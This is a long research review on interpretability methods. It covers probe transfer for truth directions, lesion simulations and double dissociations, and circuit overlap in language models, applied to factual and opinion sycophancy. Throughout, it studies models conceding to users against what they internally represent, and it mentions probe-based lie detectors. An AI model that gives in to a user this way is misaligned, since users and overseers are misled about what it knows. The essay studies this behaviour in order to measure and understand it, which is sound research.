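Transfer depends on the relative sizes of G and P. If G is much larger than P, a probe trained on affirmative statements will work on negated ones. If they are equal, it will perform at chance on them. If P is larger, it will tend to rank true negated statements below false ones. In every case, a probe along t_G alone would work on both kinds of statement.

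Vicidomini found the reversed pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415, which by this formula makes t_P about 1.5 times as long as t_G. A probe fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the same negated statements. Vicidomini also searched for the direction of largest difference in a mixture of both kinds of statement, without labels for negation. The result was almost identical to the polarity-dependent direction (cosine 0.959) and not very similar to the general one (0.157), so the shared part of a signal can be the smaller part and easy to miss.

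Having two separate truth directions may be only a stage in the model's processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on statements about the locations of cities were nearly perfect on new statements of that kind. On negated versions, their AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they worked well by the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, and after that the general direction explained more. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would have found two opposed kinds of truth and missed the single kind found in later layers.

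Extending this explanation to other behaviors requires a further test, because any two directions can be written as t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P, where t_G is half their sum and t_P is half their difference. This includes the directions for factual and opinion sycophancy in Llama. The decomposition is therefore not evidence of a shared signal, and the general direction, t_G, has to work on examples that were not used to define it.

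A reader of *Truth is Universal* similarly asked on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, whether t_G is an elementary feature of the model or just a combination of narrower ones. Bürger replied that they could not rule out a combination, but that t_G had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and realistic scenarios in which the model itself lies. The published detector identified 95% of simple lies and 82% of more complex ones. Later, *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the general direction in Qwen3-32B to statements about cities and Spanish translations, with their negations. Without refitting, it reached an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 on other true and false statements in 15 models.

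### The case that truth is local

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that models encode truth differently for different tasks. They trained probes to detect when a model's own answer is wrong, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, common-sense reasoning and the sentiment of film reviews. Most transfer scores in Mistral-7B-Instruct were above chance, but they were rarely better than a baseline that used only the probabilities the model assigned to its answer. The apparent universal signal of truth could therefore have been the model's confidence in its answer. Transfer did beat this baseline between some tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts.

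Orgad and colleagues inferred that models have several mechanisms for truthfulness, each tied to a skill, and compared them to separate circuits. Their experiments do not establish this, since they did not change anything inside the model. They also could not explain why probes transferred from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to mathematics but not in reverse. The reason may simply be that TriviaQA is noisier, since unequal noise favors transfer from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one. In Mistral, the in-domain AUC was 0.85 for TriviaQA and 0.92 for mathematics.

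Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, also probed for the correctness of the model's own answers, using seven question-answering and mathematics datasets. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. They describe this as nearly orthogonal, which is generous because the chance level in a space of 3,584 dimensions is only about 0.02. They also trained probes to use as few coordinates as possible and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. But both results compare filters, the weights a probe applies to the model's activations. When several coordinates carry the same information, training a sparse probe can select any of them, so two such probes may differ even if they detect the same thing.

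Their test on unseen tasks is much stronger. A probe trained on six of the tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. The researchers then looked for the best combination of the six single-task probes, and it also did worse than the seventh task's own probe. If the tasks shared a strong general direction, combining six different probes should have been enough to approximate it.

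Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with filters in *Correctness Is a Direction* by using differences in means. They averaged the difference between correct and incorrect answers over fifty questions each from ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU (high-school biology) and TruthfulQA. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, the cosines between the three directions were all between −0.15 and 0.15, but in Gemma-2-2B the directions partly agreed. Sampling error lowers cosines from so few questions, but a difference in noise correlations could not make difference-in-means vectors perpendicular.

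Even so, these directions do not transfer consistently. The direction from the science questions picked correct answers on related MMLU subjects 6 to 20 percentage points more often than the model's own probabilities did. It failed on TruthfulQA, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent factual correctness and truthfulness separately. A dataset cue could have contributed to the failure. Wrong answers in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, so a direction that partly tracked how familiar an answer sounds might help on science questions but favor wrong answers on TruthfulQA.

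### What would count as a general direction?

The two sides' results are more similar than their titles suggest. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their kinds of truth and lying did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They took this as confirmation that general directions exist. Azizian and colleagues also found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks came close to the task-specific probes. But they pointed out that joint training did no better than adding up the separate probes, and argued that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another in the sum.

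Directions that overlap because they agree would reinforce one another when added, so a successful sum doesn't show that they are unrelated. A probe can also succeed on every task without finding a shared signal, by combining separate signals that each contribute little on the other tasks. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a blend of specific directions that the model actually uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the general direction slightly reduced the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while most of the domain-specific directions increased it. However, their test included only factual questions, which favored directions fitted to facts.

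They also provide evidence that general and local directions coexist. After removing the directions that worked across all domains, and then those shared by several domains, they still found directions that detected truth in one domain but performed near chance in the others. If so, a probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of general and local signals, and how well it transfers depends on the proportions.

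Training on some tasks and testing on a new one separates the two views better than joint training does, but the results are mixed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that training on more varied datasets made probes generalize much better, while the number of examples mattered less. We would expect this if variety weakens the local signals and leaves a general one. Azizian and colleagues' six-task probes did not generalize this way, but six tasks may be too few, since Liu and colleagues used more than 40 datasets.

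Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. Poulis et al. distinguish the truth of a statement the model reads from the correctness of an answer it writes. Bürger et al. mainly studied the truth of statements, while Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. studied the correctness of answers. A probe for correctness may pick up signs that a question was hard for the model, and difficulty could show up differently in arithmetic and biology. There is good evidence for a general direction for the truth of simple statements, but the evidence on the correctness of a model's own answers favors local signals, at least among those a linear probe can find.

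Probes can fail to transfer even between statements that the model reads. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on statements about the location of a single city transferred to negations and to claims about two cities, but not to claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained a usable signal that the transferred probe missed. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and the researchers could not rule out an effect of length.

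The prompt mattered too. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular to those trained without it in the early and middle layers, although the statements were the same. The question also improved some transfer between tasks. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic generalized weakly to simple facts without it, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with it. If adding a question can make probes transfer, their earlier failure can't show that the model has no common signal for the two tasks.

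It is also unclear whether the two sycophancy subtypes share a mechanism. Baez and colleagues trained a combined probe on both subtypes, and it scored 0.92 on each in Llama. A probe that merely added two unrelated signals of equal strength, both equally noisy in every conversation, would have scored about 0.84. The higher score could reflect a shared signal, but it could also reflect two separate signals that each vary little in the other subtype's conversations. Testing the probes on a third subtype, such as abandoning a moral judgment under pressure, would help to decide between these explanations. If the combined probe detected this third subtype clearly better than either single-subtype probe, a general signal of giving in would be the more likely explanation.

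## Can damage to a network without modules produce a double dissociation?

Damage to a network without modules can produce a double dissociation, but the clearest cases depend on special circumstances. The network may be so small that single units matter greatly, the two tasks may be in a delicate balance, or the researcher may have picked the most extreme results from many lesions. Researchers can discover this in simulations because they build the network and know how it works before damaging it, knowledge that neuropsychologists never have about a patient.

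### How to lesion a trained network

Most of these simulations use a network with one layer each of input, hidden and output units. Each connection has a strength, or weight. A unit multiplies the activity arriving on each connection by that connection's weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into an output between 0 and 1. Training makes many small changes to the weights, which gradually reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

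Researchers lesion the network by removing some units or connections, shrinking all the weights, or adding random noise to them, and then test the network again. Bullinaria models a stroke by removing neighboring units or connections, and diseases such as Alzheimer's by changing all the weights.

Damage usually reduces a network's performance gradually, because each piece of knowledge depends on many connections. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, describe an early network that linked 20 written words to their meanings through 20 intermediate units. When researchers removed single intermediate units, only 1.4% of the network's responses were wrong. If two tasks depend on the same connections, we might expect any lesion to harm both, which would make a double dissociation impossible.

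### Small networks in which single units act as modules

In 1978, C. C. Wood found a double dissociation in a network that had learned two patterns differing at only two units. Removing one of these units damaged the memory of the first pattern, and removing the other damaged the memory of the second, although both memories depended on all the network's weights.

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, recount Shallice's objection that Wood's result depended on a close match between particular units and particular patterns, whereas a brain has so many neurons that no single one is likely to matter much. Shallice set two conditions for a simulation that would threaten the inference from double dissociations to separate systems. Each unit must have only a small influence on the output, and the researcher must not choose which units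 to remove by a complex procedure tailored to the dissociation.

Small networks easily violate the condition about influence, even when they have spare units. *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Bullinaria and Chater, 1993) trained a network with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs, about twice as many hidden units as the task required. The network had to copy a string of eight zeros and ones, but flip the last three digits if the first four were all the same. Of the 256 possible strings, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 were exceptions. The table gives the strongest dissociations from several kinds of damage.

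| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking all the weights | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Removing a single well-chosen connection could make the network fail on either kind of string while largely or completely sparing the other. The researchers concluded that the crucial units and connections had no identifiable function of their own. For example, errors on exceptions sometimes affected digits that the network only had to copy. Someone who saw only the last two rows might still propose one module for copying and another for flipping. Damage that changed all the weights, and so did not depend on any single unit, mainly harmed the exceptions.

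### Why larger networks lose the exceptions first

In 1995, the same two researchers studied how the effects of damage change as networks grow. According to Bullinaria, the double dissociations always became single dissociations as processing became more distributed. Damage impaired performance on exceptions more than on regular items, and the reverse did not occur when the two kinds of item were equally frequent.

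The explanation lies in how networks learn:

1. Training on one item changes weights that other items also use. In Bullinaria's reading network, extra training on "dint" improved the pronunciation of "tint", while extra training on "pint" made it worse. Training on "comb" had little effect.
2. The changes for regular items therefore add up, while those for irregular items partly cancel. Frequent items also cause more changes than rare ones. Regular and frequent items end up with larger totals at the output units, further beyond the threshold for a correct response.
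3. In a large network, removing a random share of the connections shrinks each total by about the same share.
4. Items that started furthest beyond the threshold are therefore the last to fail.

Bullinaria counts an output as correct if its total is beyond 2.2 in the right direction, which corresponds to an output above 0.9 or below 0.1. Suppose a regular item has a total of 11 and an irregular one has a total of 4.4. The network will get the irregular item wrong once it has lost half of its connections, and the regular item wrong once it has lost 80%. The order of failure shows only how well the network had learned each item.

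Bullinaria confirmed this order in a network with 100 hidden units. He trained it on regular and irregular items, presenting some of each kind 20 times as often as the others. Regular items survived longer than irregular items of the same frequency, and frequent items survived longer than rarer items of the same regularity. The results were similar whether he removed units, removed connections or shrank the weights.

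The third step fails in small networks because large positive and negative contributions can cancel. If contributions of +9 and −7 produce a total of 2, losing the +9 reverses the output. Bullinaria checked for this by dividing each connection's contribution by the total at the output unit. With 30 hidden units, many contributions were much larger than the total, but with 100, very few were. He found that avoiding these artefacts could take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

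### Plaut's network for concrete and abstract words

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995), the best-known challenge to this conclusion, concerns two patients with opposite reading problems. CAV read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. As with KT and WB, the earlier pair with opposite reading disorders, each patient did better than the other on one kind of word. However, when Plaut and Shallice reviewed the disorder in 1993, CAV was the only patient they knew of who read abstract words better than concrete ones.

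Plaut studied a network that he and Shallice had built to pronounce words by way of their meanings. As Bullinaria describes it, activity passed along a chain of five layers:

- 32 units for letters in particular positions
- 10 hidden units
- 98 units for features of meaning
- 10 hidden units
- 61 units for speech sounds

The meaning and sound layers also each exchanged activity with 10 "clean-up" units of their own. These units pushed a rough or incomplete pattern toward a stable one the network had learned, called an attractor. The researchers trained the network on 40 words and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones.

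Plaut damaged the network at two sites. Removing connections from the letters to the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. Concrete words had many features, so the clean-up units could often correct a poor signal from the letters. Abstract words had few features, so they depended less on the clean-up units and more on the direct path from the letters.

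The network used both sites for every word, so neither site was a module for one type of word. The dissociation arose because the two types of word depended on the sites to different degrees. Chater's example of athletes with blisters on different parts of the hand is a close parallel.

The effects of damage also varied widely around the averages. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either site could produce either deficit. Two simulated patients could therefore lose the same number of connections from the same pathway and have opposite deficits. Plaut concluded that this variation between equally large lesions raises concerns about drawing conclusions from single patients.

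### Is the dispute only about the word "module"?

Bullinaria sees no conflict between Plaut's results and his own. He accepts that the two sites are not conventional modules, but they contribute differently to the two types of word, so opposite average deficits are unsurprising. In his view, the disagreement is about whether to call the sites modules. Psychologists define the term in incompatible ways. Jerry Fodor defines a module as innate, hard-wired and closed to most outside information, while Max Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Bullinaria suggests that researchers would cause less confusion if they described their models and avoided the word.

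This reply works well for the average effects. The clean-up units contribute somewhat independently to reading, which is all that Davies's version of modularity requires. The double dissociation between sites therefore does reveal something about the network's organization, but it doesn't show that one site is for concrete words and the other for abstract ones. The same caution would apply if one set of attention heads in a model mattered more for factual sycophancy and another for opinion sycophancy.

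The network's size might explain how one site can produce both deficits, but a change of terminology does not. The hidden and clean-up layers had only 10 units each, so some random lesions may have removed connections that were unusually important for a few words. The network was small by the standard Bullinaria applies to his own simulations.

Researchers have used models without separate components for each task to challenge other inferences from double dissociations. *Commentary on Thomas* mentions the debate over whether regular and irregular past tenses depend on separate brain mechanisms or a single integrated network.

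### How two factors can produce a crossover

Bullinaria later found a way to produce a strong double dissociation in a fully distributed network. He started from a puzzling result by Marchman, whose 1993 past-tense network lost regular verbs more easily than irregular ones. Marchman had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, to imitate English. Bullinaria argues that frequency had outweighed regularity, so the result did not contradict his explanation of why items survive.

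He then trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. When they were about 30 times as frequent, the two advantages nearly balanced. Light damage mostly destroyed regular items, and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones.

With a single kind of damage, this is only a resource artefact, because the lightly damaged network does better on both kinds of item. But removing hidden units and removing connections reduced performance on the two kinds of item at different rates. Bullinaria could therefore choose amounts of each kind of damage that produced two networks, each better than the other on one kind of item. Similarly, *State-trace analysis* (2014) found that changing only a network's learning rate could create the appearance of two processes.

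This result requires two kinds of damage and a careful balance between two factors, but the balance need not be contrived. Bullinaria points out that such a balance arises naturally in languages. Irregular words tend to disappear or become regular unless people use them often, so most surviving irregular words are frequent. He says researchers must settle case by case whether this explains any real pair of patients.

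### One setting, two behaviors

Ganis and Chater designed a different kind of network to meet both of Shallice's conditions. It draws either spirals or loops by repeatedly applying one equation:

x(n+1) = λ x(n) (1 − x(n−1))

The parameter λ controls the strength of feedback. Plotting each value of x against the next produces a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Ganis and Chater replaced each part of the equation with a group of units, so that no single unit mattered much. The network drew spirals with λ at 1.95 and loops with λ at 2.05.

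Suppose damage removes more excitatory than inhibitory connections and reduces feedback by 5%. The setting for loops falls from 2.05 to about 1.95, and the network can draw only spirals. If damage instead removes more inhibitory connections and increases feedback by 5%, the setting for spirals rises from 1.95 to about 2.05, and the network can draw only loops. This is a complete double dissociation, even though both tasks use every unit in the same way.

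The example proves that a network can produce a double dissociation even when its work is spread over many units. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the network instead of training it, and chose two tasks so similar that a 5% change turned one into the other. They acknowledge that it is harder to imagine how a change in one setting could turn one way of reading into another. They also suggest testing whether people can perform two tasks at once. If they can, this explanation is unlikely to apply, because a network like this cannot draw a loop and a spiral at the same time.

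### Picking extreme cases from random variation

Malharin and colleagues tested whether Plaut's results depended on the complexity of his network. Their network had only 51 units for letters and 113 for features of meaning, with no hidden layer or clean-up units. The letter units connected to the meaning units, which also connected to one another. The vocabulary consisted of 60 concrete and 20 abstract words.

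The researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights for 40 passes through the vocabulary, but used the versions from after pass 25, when performance on the two types of word had become equally good. They made ten copies of each network, giving 100 simulated patients. In each, they removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random and measured how far the resulting patterns of meaning were from the correct ones.

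| Damaged connections | Usual result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to meaning | Abstract words worse | Some patients with concrete words worse, at every level of damage |
| Within meaning | Concrete words worse | A few borderline cases at low levels of damage |

Damage to a single site, the connections from letters to meaning, therefore produced a double dissociation. The outcome depended mainly on which connections the random lesion removed. The starting weights made little difference, since the results for copies of the same network were scattered among those for the others.

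Malharin and colleagues set no minimum for the difference between the two types of word, so a patient who was only slightly worse on concrete words counted as having the reverse deficit. That is a much weaker standard than the one set by KT and WB. The consistent, one-sided deficit after damage within the meaning layer was more informative than the double dissociation, which in this network mostly reflected chance. From the one-sided deficit, the researchers inferred that connections within the meaning layer had come to specialize in keeping the meanings of concrete words distinct.

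In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism. They argued that these were just the two tails of a bell curve.

Suppose lesions harm two tasks equally on average, but the difference between the two scores varies from lesion to lesion with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Among 100 lesions, the largest difference in each direction will typically be about 25 points. A researcher who published only the two lesions with these differences would appear to have a convincing double dissociation.

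If the average lesion harms abstract words by 10 points more than concrete ones, the most extreme lesions will harm abstract words by about 35 points more or concrete words by about 15 points more. Malharin and colleagues found a similar pattern after damage to the connections from letters to meaning, which usually produced one deficit but in a minority of cases produced the reverse. Readers who saw the whole distribution would not mistake its extremes for evidence of separate modules, but neuropsychologists tend to publish the most striking cases.

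### A modular system can suggest the wrong modules

Networks without modules can produce double dissociations, and even when a system does have modules, a double dissociation doesn't always identify its parts. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, showed this with a simple simulated electrical circuit that can do two things with a stream of *a*s and *b*s. In repetition, it outputs each letter as it arrives. In rehearsal, it keeps outputting the last letter it received and ignores new ones.

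The researchers cut each wire and damaged each component in several ways. Of the 30 lesions that impaired performance, 5 abolished only repetition, 9 abolished only rehearsal and 16 abolished both. The obvious explanation is that the circuit has one module for repetition, another for rehearsal and a third that switches between them. Damage to the switch would explain the loss of both abilities.

The circuit is a flip-flop, a basic component of computer memory. It consists of seven simple logic gates and has no part devoted to either task. At a coarser level, it has one part that lets input through or blocks it and another that holds the output, and both tasks use both parts. The double dissociation therefore suggests modules that don't exist. It also seems to rule out the correct description, because damage to a shared part would be expected to impair both tasks.

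The inference fails because it rests on the assumption that damage can only change how well a part works. A damaged logic gate may instead have its output stuck at 0 or at 1, or it may pass on one of its inputs. Chater and Ganis found that equally severe failures could have very different effects on the two tasks.

### Lesions in language models

Artefacts of small network size may still be a problem in language models, even though these are far larger than the networks in the simulations. The artefacts depend on how much influence the removed parts have, not on the total number of weights. In language models, researchers often remove whole attention heads. Gemma-3-4B has only 272 heads, and some may have a large influence on a particular output.

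A version of Bullinaria's check is possible here. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, its score along a direction w is also a sum, with one term per component and one for the token's initial vector. Dividing each term by the total would show whether a few heads dominate the score or whether large contributions cancel. The check misses indirect contributions, which a head makes by changing what later components do. A researcher may hope to find a dominant head, but a part can have a selective effect without having a function that matches it, as the crucial units in Bullinaria and Chater's network show.

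The advantage of frequent and regular items probably does carry over to language models, because it results from training shared weights by small corrections, which is also how language models learn. If a model's training data contain many more concessions about facts than about opinions, factual sycophancy might survive an ablation that eliminates opinion sycophancy, even if both depend on the same components. Gradually increasing the damage would show whether factual sycophancy disappears soon after opinion sycophancy does. This prediction is uncertain, though, because the simulations measured the loss of correct answers, and sycophancy is not a skill at answering correctly. Damage could even increase sycophancy by weakening the knowledge a model needs to hold its position.

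Another check, based on Chater and Ganis's circuit, is to ablate a head in each of the three usual ways, replacing its output with zeros, an average or its output on another input. These amount to different failures of the same part. If only one produces a selective effect, that effect may depend more on the type of damage than on the head's normal role.

Steering is more like changing the feedback in the loop-and-spiral network, because the added vector can shift a setting that both behaviors share. Suppose a model responds sycophantically whenever a single signal passes a threshold, and the signal is usually just below the threshold in factual conversations and just above it in opinion conversations. Adding a vector that strengthens the signal will increase factual sycophancy but hardly change opinion sycophancy, which is already common. Subtracting the vector will reduce opinion sycophancy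 but hardly change factual sycophancy, which is already rare. Each intervention mainly changes one behavior, even though the same mechanism produces both.

The same problem weakened Vennemeyer and colleagues' first steering test, in which the model already agreed with every true claim and almost never with a false one. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing conversations in which both behaviors occur about half the time. They can also adapt Ganis and Chater's test by having a user dispute a fact and an opinion in the same message. If the model often concedes one and defends the other, it becomes less plausible that a single setting controls how readily it gives in.

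Selection, the basis of Goldberg's complaint about discarded cases, carries over most directly to steering experiments. Suppose a vector affects factual and opinion sycophancy equally, so that half of the steered replies of each subtype are sycophantic. With 100 conversations per subtype, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Testing 32 layers at five strengths gives 160 settings. If their results were independent, the largest differences due to chance would be about 19 points in each direction. One setting would appear to control mainly factual sycophancy and another mainly opinion sycophancy. In practice, results from neighboring layers are related, which shrinks these chance differences but does not eliminate them.

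The remedy for this kind of error is to choose the layer and strength on one set of conversations and measure the effect on another. That would not have helped with Malharin and colleagues' simulated patients, because their differences came from the lesions themselves and would reappear in any new test of the same damaged network. Similarly, a random set of 20 attention heads might reliably affect factual sycophancy more than opinion sycophancy on new conversations, even if the model doesn't use separate mechanisms for the two.

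To tell such a set from a meaningful one, a researcher can ablate many random sets of the same size and see how often they produce an equally selective effect. This comparison is fair only if the researcher chose the heads for a reason other than the selectivity of their effect, such as their activity during factual concessions. Someone who searches thousands of sets for the most selective one violates Shallice's condition about how to choose a lesion, and has to compare that set with the most selective sets found by equally thorough searches in which the conversations are grouped arbitrarily. Even a set that passes this test may only be a small specific part of an otherwise shared system, like the food allergy in Chater's example.

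## Do separate directions mean separate circuits?

Researchers cannot tell from directions alone whether two behavior subtypes use the same circuit or separate ones, because directions describe activity in the residual stream, while circuits consist of components and their connections. To find out, researchers have to compare or disable components. When they do, they sometimes find that the same attention heads contribute to signals that point in unrelated directions.

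### Two networks that no probe can tell apart

Suppose a model represents pressure over a fact along a direction u₁ and pressure over an opinion along a perpendicular direction u₂. Both signals are always zero or positive. The model gives in when there is enough activity along a third direction, v. Two designs would produce this behavior:

- In the one-neuron design, a single neuron adds the two signals together and writes the total along v.
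- In the two-neuron design, one neuron reads the signal along u₁ and another reads the signal along u₂. Each writes what it reads along v.

The residual stream is identical in both designs for every conversation, so no probe at any layer can reveal which design the model has. Before the neurons act, a probe trained on factual sycophancy finds u₁ and performs at chance on opinion sycophancy. After they act, a probe along v works on both. Disabling a neuron can distinguish the designs, because it eliminates both kinds of sycophancy in the one-neuron design but only one kind in the two-neuron design.

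Steering can also distinguish the designs, but only when a vector along u₁ is subtracted. Adding the vector has the same effect in both. Subtracting it during an opinion conversation makes the one-neuron model give in less, because the negative input cancels part of the opinion signal. It has no effect in the two-neuron model, because the neuron that reads u₁ is already inactive.

### When good transfer misleads

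In brain imaging, Kaplan and colleagues treat successful transfer as direct evidence that a region represents something similarly in two contexts. Soto and Narasiwodeyar warn in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (2023) that this inference is prone to false positives because scanners measure neural activity only indirectly.

Researchers tested whether successful transfer shows that the same neurons are involved, using the primary visual cortex, where the answer is already known. Each neuron there responds to lines of a particular orientation in a particular place, so vertical and horizontal lines in the same place activate different neurons. Volunteers looked at striped patterns in a scanner, and the researchers trained a classifier to identify the position of patterns with one orientation, then tested it on patterns with other orientations. It transferred almost perfectly,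 which would normally suggest that the same neurons represent position whatever the orientation. But each voxel in the scan pools a very large number of neurons, with all orientations mixed together, so its total activity looks much the same whichever orientation is shown.

Researchers can record a language model's activations exactly, so this kind of blurring does not arise, but different components can still contribute the same thing to the residual stream. The analogy is limited because a model's later components read the residual stream, while no neuron reads a voxel's total activity. A direction that works for both subtypes may therefore be a signal that the model uses for both, even if different components produce that signal for each subtype.

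### How much do circuits overlap?

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for formal tasks, such as making verbs agree with their subjects, and functional tasks, such as recalling capital cities. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they found a circuit in three steps:

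1. They paired each input with a "corrupted" one that calls for a different answer. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is".
2. They estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if a single connection carried its activity from the corrupted input. The estimate multiplies the change in the sending component's activity by the sensitivity of the model's preference to that change.
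3. They kept the connections with the largest estimated effects, using the smallest number that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance when all the others carried corrupted activity.

They then compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well one task's circuit performs another task, where 0 is the score on fully corrupted input and 1 is the intact model's score.

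| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit performs which task |

The overlap between formal and functional circuits is low, but so is the overlap within each category. Low overlap between one formal task and one functional task therefore doesn't by itself show that the two categories have separate circuits.

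An overlap score is also hard to interpret without reference points. The circuits contained about 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections. Two random circuits with 2% each would have an overlap of about 0.01, so 0.11 is well above chance. Naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to are almost the same task, yet their circuits have an overlap of only 0.43. If the two circuits were the same size, they would share 60% of their connections. Differences in size also limit how high the score can be. The subject-verb circuit contained 0.71% of connections on average and the largest circuit 3.00%, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger one contained all of the smaller one.

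Some of the overlap came from parts of the model used in every task. Every circuit included all the multilayer perceptrons, as part of what Hanna and colleagues call a backbone. Excluding the connections common to all tasks at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Cross-task faithfulness produced a different result from overlap. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. They argue that this measure is informative because a few important connections can matter more than many minor ones. But the scores were low throughout, so even within a category, a circuit for one task usually performed other tasks poorly.

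Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used the same approach to test whether circuits reflect the task or just the words in it. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" used similar circuits. Spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words used a different circuit from calculating it, even though the expression was the same. Arithmetic and grammar circuits overlapped little and could rarely do each other's tasks, whether the researchers kept 2.5% of connections, 5%, or as many as each task needed.

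The cutoff affected some comparisons. At 2.5%, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do arithmetic reasonably well, probably because it contained more connections than spelling required. Kisako and colleagues also caution that low overlap does not necessarily mean the mechanisms are independent, since a small number of shared connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks.

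### The best evidence for separate components

The strongest evidence that models have separate components for different abilities comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain. For each task, they identified the most important 0.1% of neurons in the multilayer perceptrons. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains.

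They then disabled each task's neurons by replacing their activity with activity from an alternative version of the problem, and measured accuracy on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains.

| Disabled neurons | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
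| Language | 20.4 | Less than 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is close to a double dissociation within a single model. The researchers got similar results when they replaced the neurons' activity with zeros or averages instead. In GPT-2, an older model that cannot do the reasoning tasks, they found a division between language and everything else but not between the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the divisions between kinds of reasoning in the other models reflect reasoning and not just vocabulary, although GPT-2 differs from those models in many ways. A separate check for how similar the prompts are in meaning supports the same conclusion.

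Hanna and colleagues found much weaker signs of such a division. They studied smaller models and used more varied tasks within each category. Han and colleagues included many close variants, such as the same sums written in digits and in words, which would raise the average overlap within a domain.

These results do not imply that subtypes of a behavior have separate components. Factual and opinion sycophancy are probably more alike than grammar and social reasoning, and in Han and colleagues' experiments, damaging the neurons for one task usually impaired other tasks in the same domain. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* also reports shared units for subtypes of grammatical agreement. Even low overlap would not show that the components are separate. Two tasks with an overlap of 12.9% share only about 23% of their most important neurons,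 yet disabling one task's neurons lowered accuracy on the other by about 26 points on average.

The method of choosing neurons also matters, because some neurons have activity up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. These neurons are likely to show large differences between any two kinds of input, and setting them to zero can disrupt the whole model, whatever they normally do. Hanna and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues. That study identified "language" neurons by how differently they responded to sentences and to lists of non-words, and found that setting these neurons to zero harmed the models' performance.

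### The same heads, different directions

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared components for behaviors much closer to the two subtypes of sycophancy, ranking attention heads by how much their output changed between two conditions. For sycophancy, the user gave either a wrong or a right answer to a trivia question. For factual judgment, the model read either a false or a true statement. Across twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads for one task were also top heads for the other (median 67%). Chance would predict an overlap of about one head.

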